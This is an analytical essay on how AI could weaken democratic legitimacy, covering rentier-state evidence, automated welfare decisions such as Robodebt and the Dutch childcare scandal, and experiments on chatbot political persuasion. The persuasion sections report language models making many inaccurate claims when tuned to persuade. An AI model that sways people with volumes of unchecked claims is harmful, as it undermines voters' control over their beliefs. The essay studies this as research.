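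In the same example, suppose that a revolt still destroys half the economy, as it did before AI, but now has only a one in five chance of success, and that the rebels lose everything if they fail. They can expect an average of 10 units, a fifth of 50, which is the same as if μ had risen to 0.9. Even if revolt destroyed only a tenth of the economy, they could expect only 18 units, less than the 20 they already have. A government that no longer needs human soldiers and police could therefore be secure even if its economy was easy to seize. The drop in police hiring that Beraja and colleagues found in China is a small step in that direction.

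### Lost revenue and lost dependence

Governments might also collect a smaller share of output in tax if AI replaces workers, because many of them tax wages more heavily than profits. Suppose, for example, that a government taxes income from labour at 25% and income from capital, such as profits and rent, at 15%, and has no other taxes. If labour receives 60% of all income, revenue is 21% of output (0.60 × 25% + 0.40 × 15%). If labour's share falls to 40%, revenue falls to 19% (0.40 × 25% + 0.60 × 15%).

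| Labour's share of income | Revenue as a share of output | Part of revenue that comes from labour | Growth needed to restore revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21% | 71% | None |
| 40% | 19% | 53% | About 11% |
| 0% | 15% | 0% | 40% |

An economy growing at 3% a year would make up the revenue lost in the second row in under four years. Even in the bottom row, where nobody earns wages, revenue is less than a third below the top row's, and growth of 40% would restore it. An AI-driven boom might provide that growth quickly. But the government would still collect no tax from workers, however much the economy grew, so it would no longer depend on them for revenue.

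The calculation leaves out some difficulties. Unemployed people need support, so spending would rise just as the tax base changed. Companies can also move their profits to countries with lower taxes. If competition between governments pushed the tax on capital down to 10%, revenue in the second row would be 16% of output, and the economy would have to grow by about 31% to make up the loss. These fiscal problems are serious, but a government could address them with higher taxes on profits or consumption. A tax reform that replaced the lost revenue would not make the government need its citizens again, and if it relied on a few large AI companies, the government would be more careful to please them.

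Governments differ in where their money comes from. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, according to Drago and Laine's figures. In the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, taxes on companies provided 11.5% of revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest using these figures as a gauge, and expect the intelligence curse to have taken hold when the budgets of advanced economies start to look like those of resource-rich states. This gauge is useful for tracking whether governments still depend on their citizens for tax, but it wouldn't detect a government that still taxed wages but had automated its army.

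### What happened in oil states

Countries that depend on oil income are the closest thing to a test of the argument. Social scientists call them rentier states because their governments rely on income from a resource, known as rent, instead of taxing what their people produce. Outcomes for their citizens differ. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

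Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who fear a revolt buy off the public with welfare, as Oman's did. This fits the revolution constraint well, but it also makes Oman a poor model for an age of AI. Drago and Laine argue that rulers who give welfare out of fear can take it away when they stop being afraid, and that AI could let them spot nearly every serious threat in advance.

The political scientist Michael Ross pooled yearly data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found a strong link between oil exports and authoritarian rule, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of other commodities did not. Ross tested several explanations, including that governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, which reduces the demand for democracy, and that they can spend more on internal security. Both explanations would apply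 to a government with a large income from AI.

This design can mislead because countries with a lot of oil income may differ from others in ways the researcher cannot see. A country with weak institutions, for example, may fail to develop other industries and end up both dependent on oil and undemocratic. Haber and Menaldo (2009), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. They found that when countries became more dependent on resources, they did not become less democratic or less likely to complete a transition to democracy. In the published version (2011), they identify lasting differences between countries as the most serious source of bias in earlier work.

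Andersen and Ross (2012) then reexamined Haber and Menaldo's data and models in *The Big Oil Change*. They concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that a pronounced resource curse had existed since about 1980. They attribute the change to governments in developing countries gaining control of oil profits in the 1970s, most of which had previously gone to foreign companies. Until then, oil could do little to make these governments less dependent on their citizens.

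A few countries are home to most frontier AI developers, and the governments that tax those companies could come to resemble oil states after 1980. A country that buys its AI from abroad would be more like an oil producer before the 1970s, because much of the profit would go to foreign companies. Its revenue from wage taxes would shrink, but its government would probably still depend on whatever its citizens could earn.

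Later work has not ended the disagreement. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent used several statistical methods in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* and found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three standard measures of democracy and political freedom. Ross (2013) reviewed the field in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and concluded that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. These findings could both be true, since a dictatorship can last longer without scoring lower on measures of democracy.

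Together, the studies provide reasonable evidence that oil money has helped dictators stay in power since about 1980. The evidence that it destroys established democracies is much weaker, and most of the countries where people worry about the intelligence curse are established democracies. But every oil state has still needed people as soldiers, police and officials. A government with advanced AI might not, so the effect of AI could be larger than any effect in the oil data.

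### Norway and the power of the vote

Norway has turned its oil into one of the highest standards of living in the world. Its sovereign wealth fund, which invests the oil money on the public's behalf, was worth over $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, or more than $300,000 per person. Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable and mostly honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that were already relatively democratic did not.

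This supports the objection that voters in an established democracy do not need economic leverage, because the law counts their votes equally whatever they earn. Retired people, for example, pay little tax on wages and cannot strike, yet governments compete for their support and avoid cutting their pensions. If most people stopped working, they would still be a majority and could vote for a share of what AI produced.

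Acemoglu's model helps explain why this works. In the model, citizens can threaten revolt only occasionally, when they manage to organise. The rich can promise to share their income, but everyone knows they will want to stop once the threat has passed. If threats are rare, citizens can expect little from the promise and may revolt anyway. The rich can avoid this by giving citizens the vote, which lets them set taxes even when they cannot threaten revolt. On this account, democracy is meant to outlast the threat that produced it, so the absence of a threat should not be enough to end it.

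The basic version of Acemoglu's model assumes that the rich cannot take the vote back. Real elites sometimes do, and Acemoglu's own examples include twentieth-century Argentina, which went back and forth between democracy and coups. If elites can cancel elections, it matters whether they have to fear what citizens might do later. In a version of the model without elections, the rich share some income even in quiet times, because they expect a revolt at the next opportunity if they stop. The less likely that opportunity is, the less they can credibly promise to share, and the amount shrinks to nothing as the likelihood approaches zero. Even a long quiet period therefore leaves the rich some reason to share, unless both sides know it is permanent. AI could make it permanent if it replaced the people who enforce a ruler's orders.

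The example of pensioners has a similar weakness. Workers expect to retire one day, and many have retired parents, so a government that abandoned pensioners would anger people it needs. No democracy has yet had to look after a majority of citizens whom its economy could do without. That includes Norway, which gets most of its state revenue from sources other than oil and relies on Norwegians to staff its army, police and ministries.

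Kulveit and colleagues add that elections could continue, but winning one may no longer bring much control if AI systems draft laws and carry them out in ways that neither voters nor politicians can follow. They also think that governments would have less to lose by rolling back civil liberties once citizens contributed little to the state. This second risk depends on citizens losing economic leverage, but the first could arise even if everyone still had a job, and better oversight of government software might prevent it.

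The objection seems sound for established democracies as long as most taxes, and nearly all soldiers and officials, still come from the public. It weakens as AI takes over enforcement, because the right to vote then depends on habit, conviction and the honesty of whoever controls the AI. Drago and Laine take the objection seriously. They regard democracy as a likely precondition for avoiding the curse, but they warn that few countries govern themselves as well as Norway, and that global freedom declined in 2024 for the nineteenth consecutive year.

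### Income, ownership and leverage

The most familiar response to mass unemployment is a guaranteed income, which the government would pay to everyone. This could prevent much poverty, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that people who lived on such payments might be richer than they are now. But the revolution constraint shows that the payments would not restore citizens' leverage. If θ is 0.8 and μ is 0.9, payments that raise the citizens' share of income from 20% to 40% return inequality to its earlier level, with θ at 0.6, but leave μ unchanged. A later government could still cut the citizens' share to just above 10% before a revolt became worthwhile, so the payments would last only as long as votes, laws or goodwill protected them.

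Drago and Laine also warn that a government that taxed AI companies to pay for a guaranteed income could fall behind rivals that let the companies reinvest the money. Governments would also find it hard to extend payments to people in other countries, including countries where AI had replaced workers but there were no AI companies to tax. They cite *The Great Leveler*, which attributes all large past reductions in inequality to war, revolution, state collapse or pandemics. If this is right, it would be risky to wait until inequality is extreme before redistributing.

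Public ownership goes further than taxation, because it gives the public a claim on profits before they reach anyone else. Norway's fund is the obvious model. A government could buy stakes in AI companies, or require companies to hand them over, and pay the dividends to citizens. But when the state holds the shares, the money passes through the officials citizens are trying to hold accountable. A government that owned much of the AI industry would be closer to Saudi Arabia's position than one that only taxed it. Norway's institutions protect it from this danger, and without them the fund would offer little protection.

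Shares in citizens' own names would probably be harder to take away. People would have an income that did not depend on each year's budget, and could spend some of it on campaigns, lawyers or newspapers. A government could only confiscate the shares openly, which would make it easier for people to organise against it. The law would need to stop people from selling their shares when they were short of money, or ownership might soon become concentrated again. Shareholders would still rely on courts to enforce their rights, so the proposal would strengthen democratic institutions but could not replace them.

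A company's promise to share its profits offers much less security. OpenAI originally adopted a structure that would have distributed profits above a certain limit to the world, but Drago and Laine reported in April 2025 that the company was already changing the structure to remove limits on what it could keep.

Drago and Laine prefer to keep people economically useful. They want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and to give powerful systems to individuals and small businesses. People would then keep their leverage because governments and companies would still need them. However, this conflicts with their own account of pyramid replacement, in which firms that keep humans involved lose to firms that do not. Better tools for workers can delay that outcome, but if AI eventually does the same work better alone, preventing it would also require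 governments to change what firms find profitable.

Governments could also keep people in positions where a refusal matters. For example, legislators could require human officers to authorise the use of force and human judges to approve detentions. In terms of the model, this would help keep a future revolt or mass protest possible, and so limit how far a ruler could go without provoking one. However, Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on humans for defence to be at a disadvantage against countries that give more power to AI, so a democracy would find such rules easier to keep if its rivals adopted them too.

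## Whether citizens accept government by automated decision

Officials decide whether a particular person gets a pension, a visa or a tax demand, and most people's direct dealings with the state consist of decisions like these. A government that automates these decisions may need fewer officials. Citizens may also have less reason to accept the decisions, and this could happen long before AI can replace most workers. The main worry is throughput legitimacy, which comes from how a government reaches its decisions.

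### From sorting files to deciding cases

*Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance* (Young, Bullock and Lecy, 2019) uses the term artificial discretion for AI that supports or replaces an official's judgement. In the simplest use, AI turns images, sensor readings or free text into data that an office can process. AI can also advise an official who makes the decision, for example by predicting whether a small business will repay a loan, or it can make the decision without an official. Young and colleagues think that full automation suits tasks that need little discretion, such as issuing parking tickets, and that AI works better as an adviser when a task is less structured or its goals are harder to define.

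In 2020, Bullock and Kim described artificial bureaucrats, AI agents that would hold a position in an agency and exercise judgement across many kinds of task. Bullock and colleagues imagine AI doing the job of a policy analyst. Several sub-agents review regulations, check case law and ask outsiders for data, and a human administrator then approves or rejects their combined recommendation. The US government's 2023 inventory of its own AI uses listed over 1,000, but none were like this. Most produced data or supported human decisions.

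Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026), in *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, found that between 2019 and 2024, the share of routine staff fell and the share of experts grew in US federal agencies with more jobs exposed to AI. This doesn't prove that AI replaced anyone, because a job can be exposed to AI before an agency has bought any.

### Reasons, an author and an appeal

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, argues that automation can damage a government's right to rule even when the automated systems work well. By "algocracy" he means government through algorithms that collect and organise the data behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part. He intends the word to be neutral and is not predicting that machines will seize power. He sets aside privacy and secret data collection to concentrate on opacity, meaning people's inability to understand how a system reaches its results.

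1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves people less room to do either.
3. Therefore, this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher adapted the argument from the philosopher David Estlund's objection to epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund argues that knowing more than other people does not give someone the right to command them, a point that *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) summarises as the "expert/boss fallacy". For example, a doctor's knowledge of what you should eat does not entitle her to fine you for eating something else.

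One objection to premise 1 is that people need only a rough idea of what a system is for. Taxpayers might know, for example, that software picks out likely tax evaders without knowing what it looks for. Danaher thinks this is too little to justify coercing people who are moral equals. He thinks they need to be able to examine and criticise the factors the system uses, though not every line of code. In support of premise 2, he gives several reasons why governments would struggle to make their systems understandable. Trade secrets and fears that people will game the system keep the details hidden. Machine learning produces rules that programmers did not write and often cannot interpret. New software is also built on older software by other teams, so even someone who understood each part might not understand the result.

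Abiri adds that, besides losing reasons, people may be unable to see who wrote the rules, especially when a company designed the system, and may have no effective way to challenge a decision. In his view, an agency could publish stable principles for the whole system, send a short letter with reasons when a decision has serious consequences, and offer an impartial review by a fixed deadline, without giving a full technical explanation of every output.

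Human officials can be opaque too. An official may refuse a claim out of prejudice, perhaps without realizing it, and give a respectable reason instead. But her stated reason is still useful, because a tribunal can check whether it is true and whether the law allows it. This suggests that opacity is harmful mainly because it blocks appeals and hides unlawful rules. An agency could prevent much of that harm without making its software fully transparent, so premise 2 is less worrying than Danaher supposes.

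### A benefits office that makes fewer mistakes

An AI system that makes fewer mistakes than human officials can still leave more eligible people without a benefit if it cannot explain its decisions. Suppose 100,000 people who qualify for a disability benefit apply for it. Human officials wrongly refuse 6,000 of them but explain why, and two-thirds of those refused win on appeal, which leaves 2,000 without the benefit. An AI system wrongly refuses only 3,000, but it cannot explain its refusals, so applicants don't know what evidence to send. Only one in six of them wins on appeal, which leaves 2,500 without the benefit.

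The numbers are invented, but they show that an agency should compare error rates after appeals. An agency that measures accuracy only at the first decision will miss part of the harm that unexplained refusals cause.

Now suppose that the system improves until it wrongly refuses only 1,000 people, none of whom wins on appeal. It would then do better than the officials by any count, so output legitimacy would be a reason to keep it. Joseph Raz's account of authority might also support keeping it. Rost points out that Raz requires people to be able to judge an authority's track record, but not to understand its reasoning. Independent doctors could provide that record by re-examining a random sample of refusals. Even so, none of the refused applicants would know why they were refused, and the 1,000 refused wrongly would have no way to show that the state had made a mistake.

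The agency can avoid most of this dilemma by letting the software approve claims but not refuse them. An applicant who gets the money has little need for an explanation, although taxpayers would still want the approvals audited. If the software recommends a refusal, an official would have to examine the claim and give a written reason that the applicant can contest. This would keep most of the gain in speed, but the safeguard works only if the official does not simply copy the recommendation.

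### Robodebt

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, software issued debt claims that people had to disprove. People on unemployment and student benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office had figures for their annual income. Before the scheme, staff investigated when the two didn't match, for example by asking employers for payslips.

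From 2015, the government moved this work to an automated system and asked recipients to explain the mismatch themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years before. If they did not reply or could not find their payslips, the software divided their annual income by 26 and treated the result as their earnings for every fortnight. A student might earn A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then stop working and claim benefits for the next six months. The software would treat her as having earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits and calculate that she owed money.

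Staff had been starting about 20,000 of these investigations a year, and the automated system could start that many in a week. The debts went to private collectors, and some families blamed the scheme for suicides.

Tribunal members began overturning individual debts in 2017, because an average does not prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department did not challenge these rulings in a higher court, but it kept using the method. In November 2019, it finally conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato, a local government worker, was unlawful. The judge in a later class action put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this, which it agreed to repay.

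The governing coalition lost the 2022 election, though Robodebt was only one of many issues. The new Labor government set up a royal commission, which reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and that government lawyers had warned in 2014 about averaging. Establishing publicly who was responsible had taken eight years from the start of the scheme, which illustrates Abiri's point about authorship. In 2025, the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

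### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and checks later whether they qualified. After a fraud case in 2013 involving Bulgarian gangs, politicians demanded tougher checks. The authority began using a model that gave each application a risk score, and officials examined the applications with the highest scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to Amnesty International, the officials were not told why the model had flagged a family.

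The penalties came from how people interpreted the law. If a parent left out a signature or failed to pay a small part of the childcare bill, officials could demand back the entire year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. They also treated many parents as fraudsters and denied them repayment plans. Parents could appeal, but the country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

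Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised well over 30,000. Many lost homes or jobs. A parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned the following month. Yet Rutte's party won the most seats in the March 2021 election, and he led the next government.

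### What carries over to advanced AI

Both governments used simple systems. Robodebt relied on simple division. The Dutch model was trained on past cases, but it was tiny compared with today's AI and only selected people for investigation. An advanced system could detect from a student's bank statements that she had stopped working in June. It might even have flagged to the Australian department that averaging income was unlawful, although the department's own lawyers had already given that warning.

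More capable software would therefore fix some of what went wrong, but it would not make an agency less willing to ignore a warning. It also would not change the effect of scale, since a mistake in a shared system affects everyone at once, while a careless official harms only the people whose files she handles. Young and colleagues warned that artificial discretion is so easy to scale that it encourages overambitious policies. Their advice to automate tasks that need little discretion would not have prevented Robodebt, because calculating a debt appears to need little. Officials had used discretion earlier, when finding out what someone had really earned, and the new scheme removed that step.

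Robodebt was also easier to defeat because it was simple. Students, lawyers and tribunal members could all see why averaging gave the wrong answer. If a large AI model had produced the same debts from hundreds of factors, they might have known the debts were wrong but been unable to prove that the method was flawed.

Advanced AI could write each person a fluent explanation, which earlier systems could not. But the explanation might not match what produced the decision, and an applicant would then waste her appeal disputing reasons that weren't the real ones. Bullock and colleagues describe two ways to address this: studying the internal parts of a model, and having the model write out intermediate steps that auditors can read. They consider the first promising but still immature, especially for large models. Until such methods are reliable, it would be safer for an agency to require reasons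 that a reviewer can check against the applicant's file, however the model reached its decision.

### What survey experiments find

These failures show how people react when automation harms them, but researchers have also tested how people judge automated decisions before anything has gone wrong. In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) asked 1,205 German adults to read about a procedure for choosing wind turbine sites. The sites were proposed either by a citizens' council or by an AI system that used technical data and information about what local people would accept. A regional authority made the final decision in both versions. Some participants also read a minister's statement that presented energy as a matter of national security.

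Participants rated the council version slightly higher on input legitimacy, meaning whether people like them could influence the decision. The researchers detected no difference in output legitimacy or in throughput legitimacy, which they measured by asking whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. The security message did not significantly change any of these comparisons.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of AI, as Lünich and colleagues acknowledge, because it compared AI with a citizens' council, which gives people a direct say. That makes it surprising that AI did not do worse. But participants may not have seen much difference between the two versions, since they rated the role of technology at about 3.6 on a five-point scale in the AI version and 3.2 in the other. The researchers collected the answers in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so opinions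 may have changed.

*Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, an earlier study by two of the same researchers, compared how 572 participants rated decisions by EU politicians alone, by AI alone, and by both together. Participants again rated the politicians highest on input legitimacy, but they rated the politicians and the mixed arrangement equally on the fairness of the process and on results. Other studies also tend to find that people prefer AI with human involvement to AI alone.

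Findings on fairness are less consistent. Lünich and colleagues cite some studies in which people thought algorithms were fairer than humans, some in which they thought the reverse, and some that found no difference. In one study of the US tax agency, people saw AI as more competent but human decisions as more sincere and benevolent. The type of decision seems to matter a great deal, as does whether people are asked about AI in general or about a specific use. In a separate survey, only about 15% of Germans supported using AI in political decisions in general, yet the wind-turbine experiment found little resistance to a specific use.

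### Acceptance is not justification

All these experiments measure perceived legitimacy, so they cannot show whether an automated decision would be justified. For example, someone may accept an unlawful decision because the letter announcing it looks official.

In a study from China that Abiri cites, Fu, Xu and Zhang found that people considered a policy more legitimate when the government presented it in legal form, even if the policy was online censorship and no independent courts or guaranteed rights backed it. Signs of fair treatment, such as a chance to be heard, had a larger effect than legal form. Abiri warns that organisations can exploit this by publishing policies and setting up review boards that change very little.

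Participants in these experiments were also not personally affected by the decisions. An Australian who read in 2016 that software would help recover overpaid benefits might well have approved, because the plan sounded reasonable and she did not expect to receive a debt notice. A more useful survey would question people who had received adverse decisions, and compare those who were given reasons and a hearing with those who weren't.

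### The case for better service

Governments also lose legitimacy by being slow, inconsistent or corrupt. A disabled person who waits nine months for an official to approve her benefit is harmed, even if the approval letter explains everything. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, notes that AI could in theory reduce inconsistency caused by junior officials each using their own discretion, though he also thinks its opacity threatens core values of administrative law. Young and colleagues add that human decisions vary with tiredness and mood, and that some officials use their discretion to win favours. If software treated similar people alike, it would improve the fairness of the process as well as the results.

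The best-known measurement comes from a 2018 study of bail in New York City, in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions of which defendants would miss court or reoffend. They estimated that following the algorithm could cut crime by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to about 42% without more crime. These estimates come from a simulation using past cases, and a city that adopted the algorithm might gain less because judges could ignore it. Defendants would also still be entitled to know why they were in jail.

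Danaher accepts that such systems can have large benefits, so he rejects blocking them altogether. He also discusses the lawyer Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automation could protect minorities from biased officials. The Dutch scandal shows that whether it does depends on what people put into the system. Still, investigators could inspect the written model and found that it used nationality, which was easier to prove than an official's private prejudice would have been.

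Better service is a good reason to automate, and it can strengthen a government that citizens have stopped relying on. A government that automates still needs to explain its decisions and hear appeals so that it can find out when its service has got worse. The Australian government counted the debts raised by Robodebt, its automated debt-recovery scheme, as savings, so its own figures made the scheme look like a success.

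### When human review is a real safeguard

The usual remedy is to have a person check the software's decisions. In terms Danaher borrows from the debate about military drones, a human is "in the loop" if the system acts only on her command, "on the loop" if it acts by itself but she can override it, and "out of the loop" if she can do neither. These labels describe what the person is allowed to do, and an official in the loop may still approve everything. Danaher doubts that any single remedy, including human review, would be enough, though he thinks a combination might be.

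Human review changed very few automated decisions in Polish job centres. From 2014, the centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. They had little time for each person, and some feared having to justify a change to their supervisors, though the low rate could also mean that the software was nearly always right. The government abandoned the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it.

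Officials do not always trust software more than people. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants a prediction attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, and the civil servants followed the algorithm no more readily. This is mildly reassuring, but they took part soon after the benefits scandal and may have been unusually cautious. They also had no queue of cases. An official who has to review 200 cases in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and may be able to finish only by agreeing with the software.

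Review is more likely to work if officials see the original evidence before the recommendation, have time to read it, and face no penalty for disagreeing. They also need to know why the software flagged a case, which Dutch officials did not know. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) adds that AI should support officials' own moral judgement without transferring it to another organisation, such as the software's supplier, and that those officials must answer to elected politicians.

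An agency can test whether its reviewers are deferring to the software by secretly adding cases with known mistakes to their queue and counting how many they catch. If they catch 9 out of 10 but rarely change other decisions, the software is probably accurate. If they catch only 1 out of 10, the review does little to correct the software's mistakes.

Even a careful reviewer may be able to correct only the case she is reviewing. Independent tribunal members in Australia understood the flaw in Robodebt and overturned debts because of it, but their rulings did not bind the department in other cases. Legislators could fix this by requiring an agency that keeps losing on the same point either to appeal to a higher court or to stop applying the disputed rule to anyone.

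## How AI affects elections and public opinion

Elections are the main source of input legitimacy, so AI could damage a democracy by interfering with them even if every ministry worked well. Warnings about this often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that AI changes how people vote. The second is that AI distorts what officials learn about public opinion between elections from letters, consultations and polls. The third is that belief in AI manipulation lowers trust in democracy, whether or not any manipulation took place. For example, a flood of machine-written letters could mislead a legislator without changing any votes, and a losing candidate could persuade supporters that the election was stolen using deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI) even if nobody had used any.

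### How well AI persuades

The largest experiments involved the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved participants almost 12 points towards the position it argued for. This figure measures the average change in agreement, not the share of people who changed sides, since someone who moves from 20 to 32 is still opposed.

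Giving AI models personal information so they could tailor their arguments to each person, a use many people fear, made them more persuasive by less than half a point on average. Telling models to provide facts and evidence had a larger effect, making them 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Persuasive models can also be inexpensive. After some extra work to select its most persuasive replies, a small open-source model did about as well as a much larger one from OpenAI.

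Making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Across all the conversations, 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate, but the share for the March version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it had to concentrate on facts. The researchers estimated that choosing every setting for maximum persuasion would shift opinions by about 16 points, with almost 30% of claims inaccurate. Lying did not seem to help, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims.

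People may be easier to persuade about housing policy than about a presidential candidate. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek et al., 2025) tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of candidates. Among about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. Americans may have been harder to persuade because they already knew both candidates well. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

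In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told every model to be truthful. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) concluded that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what the models "know". A campaign could therefore spread falsehoods without intending to.

None of this showed whether AI was more persuasive than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for doing well. AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did,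 and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

The AI models' advantage over debaters seems to come mainly from speed. The models wrote about 294 words per reply and responded in under a second, while debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to human speed and length, their advantage over debaters who had practised against AI disappeared. This suggests that AI wins by producing more claims, about 37 per conversation, rather than through special insight into the listener. The result may therefore not carry over to speech, or to a conversation with a friend.

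Participants were bad at noticing errors. The share of claims that were false had almost no relationship to whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up. This matters for judging when persuasion makes a preference inauthentic, in Scharpf's sense. Giving voters facts is a fair way to change their minds, and learning something true from a chatbot does them no harm. But a voter who hears 37 claims and cannot tell which are false has less control over her beliefs than she thinks.

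### From a paid survey to an election

The effects in these experiments could be much smaller in a real campaign. The researchers paid participants, and the persuasive conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes, which few voters would give to an unsolicited text message. Participants also heard only one side, whereas in a campaign the other side responds. Much of the effect also wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

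Suppose that a campaign's chatbot contacts a million voters and 2% of them, or 20,000 people, have a full conversation with it. If it persuades 3% of those people to switch from the rival to its own candidate, the candidate gains 600 votes and the rival loses 600. This changes the margin by 1,200 votes, or 0.12% of the million. If these invented numbers are realistic, a persuasive chatbot would decide only very close elections. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. A rival with an equally good chatbot could cancel much of the gain.

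This reasoning applies less well to the general-purpose chatbots that hundreds of millions of people already use every week, sometimes to discuss politics. A chatbot that leaned towards one party would already have an audience, and repeated conversations might keep the effect from fading. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies behind these models could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions the models can be used to argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to them.

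Evidence from the 2024 elections is mostly about fake content, and it is fairly reassuring. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the primary. But such cases were rarer than many people had feared. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They thought that people could have made most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year. Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure, and fact-checkers can count only what they notice. They cannot see private conversations with chatbots, which the experiments suggest are the more persuasive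 use of AI.

Campaigns have begun using AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports of this from 2026, including a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. The tool was therefore available for the US midterms in November 2026, but the earlier method of counting deepfakes would miss its use. These reports do not show that the conversations changed votes. To find out, a campaign would have to choose at random which voters the chatbot contacted, then compare their turnout and stated vote with those of voters it did not contact.

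Foreign governments also struggle to find an audience. According to Hybrid CoE's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026), influence networks linked to China and Russia have used AI since at least 2022, which makes their content cheaper to produce and easier to personalise. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described ChatGPT accounts that promoted a supposed expert community called the International Burke Institute. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, writes that the institute had papers, an index and a list of real experts who had never agreed to appear on it. Its posts still reached few people.

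### Romania's annulled election

Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the country's 2024 presidential election. AI had a much smaller role in the court's reasons than in the accounts of commentators, who often present the annulment as a case of AI manipulating voters.

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election on 24 November with 22.94% of the vote. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. Agerpres' *Declassified documents from CSAT/Romania* (2024) reported that the notes described a TikTok campaign costing one million euros and the actions of a state-backed cyber actor. The Romanian Intelligence Service (2024) wrote that some of the influencers promoting Georgescu had deliberately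 left paid posts unmarked. On 6 December, two days before the second round, the court unanimously annulled the whole election.

The Constitutional Court of Romania found in *Hotărârea nr.32* (2024) that one unnamed candidate had benefited from aggressive promotion that evaded election law and abused social media algorithms. His campaign material lacked legally required labels, and he had declared zero spending, which the notes before the court contradicted. The ruling mentions AI in several places, but not in these findings.

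| Paragraph of the ruling | What the judges wrote about AI | Its role in the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 17 | The title of a declaration on digital technologies and AI | Legal citation |
| 11 | According to the notes, the campaign used digital technologies and AI without transparency | Summary of an allegation |
| 15 | Equal opportunity depends partly on how candidates use AI systems | General principle |
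| 16 | Candidates and parties must be open about using AI | General principle |
| 14, 16 and 18 | Nothing in the findings, which concern algorithms, "digital technologies", labels and money | Grounds for annulment |

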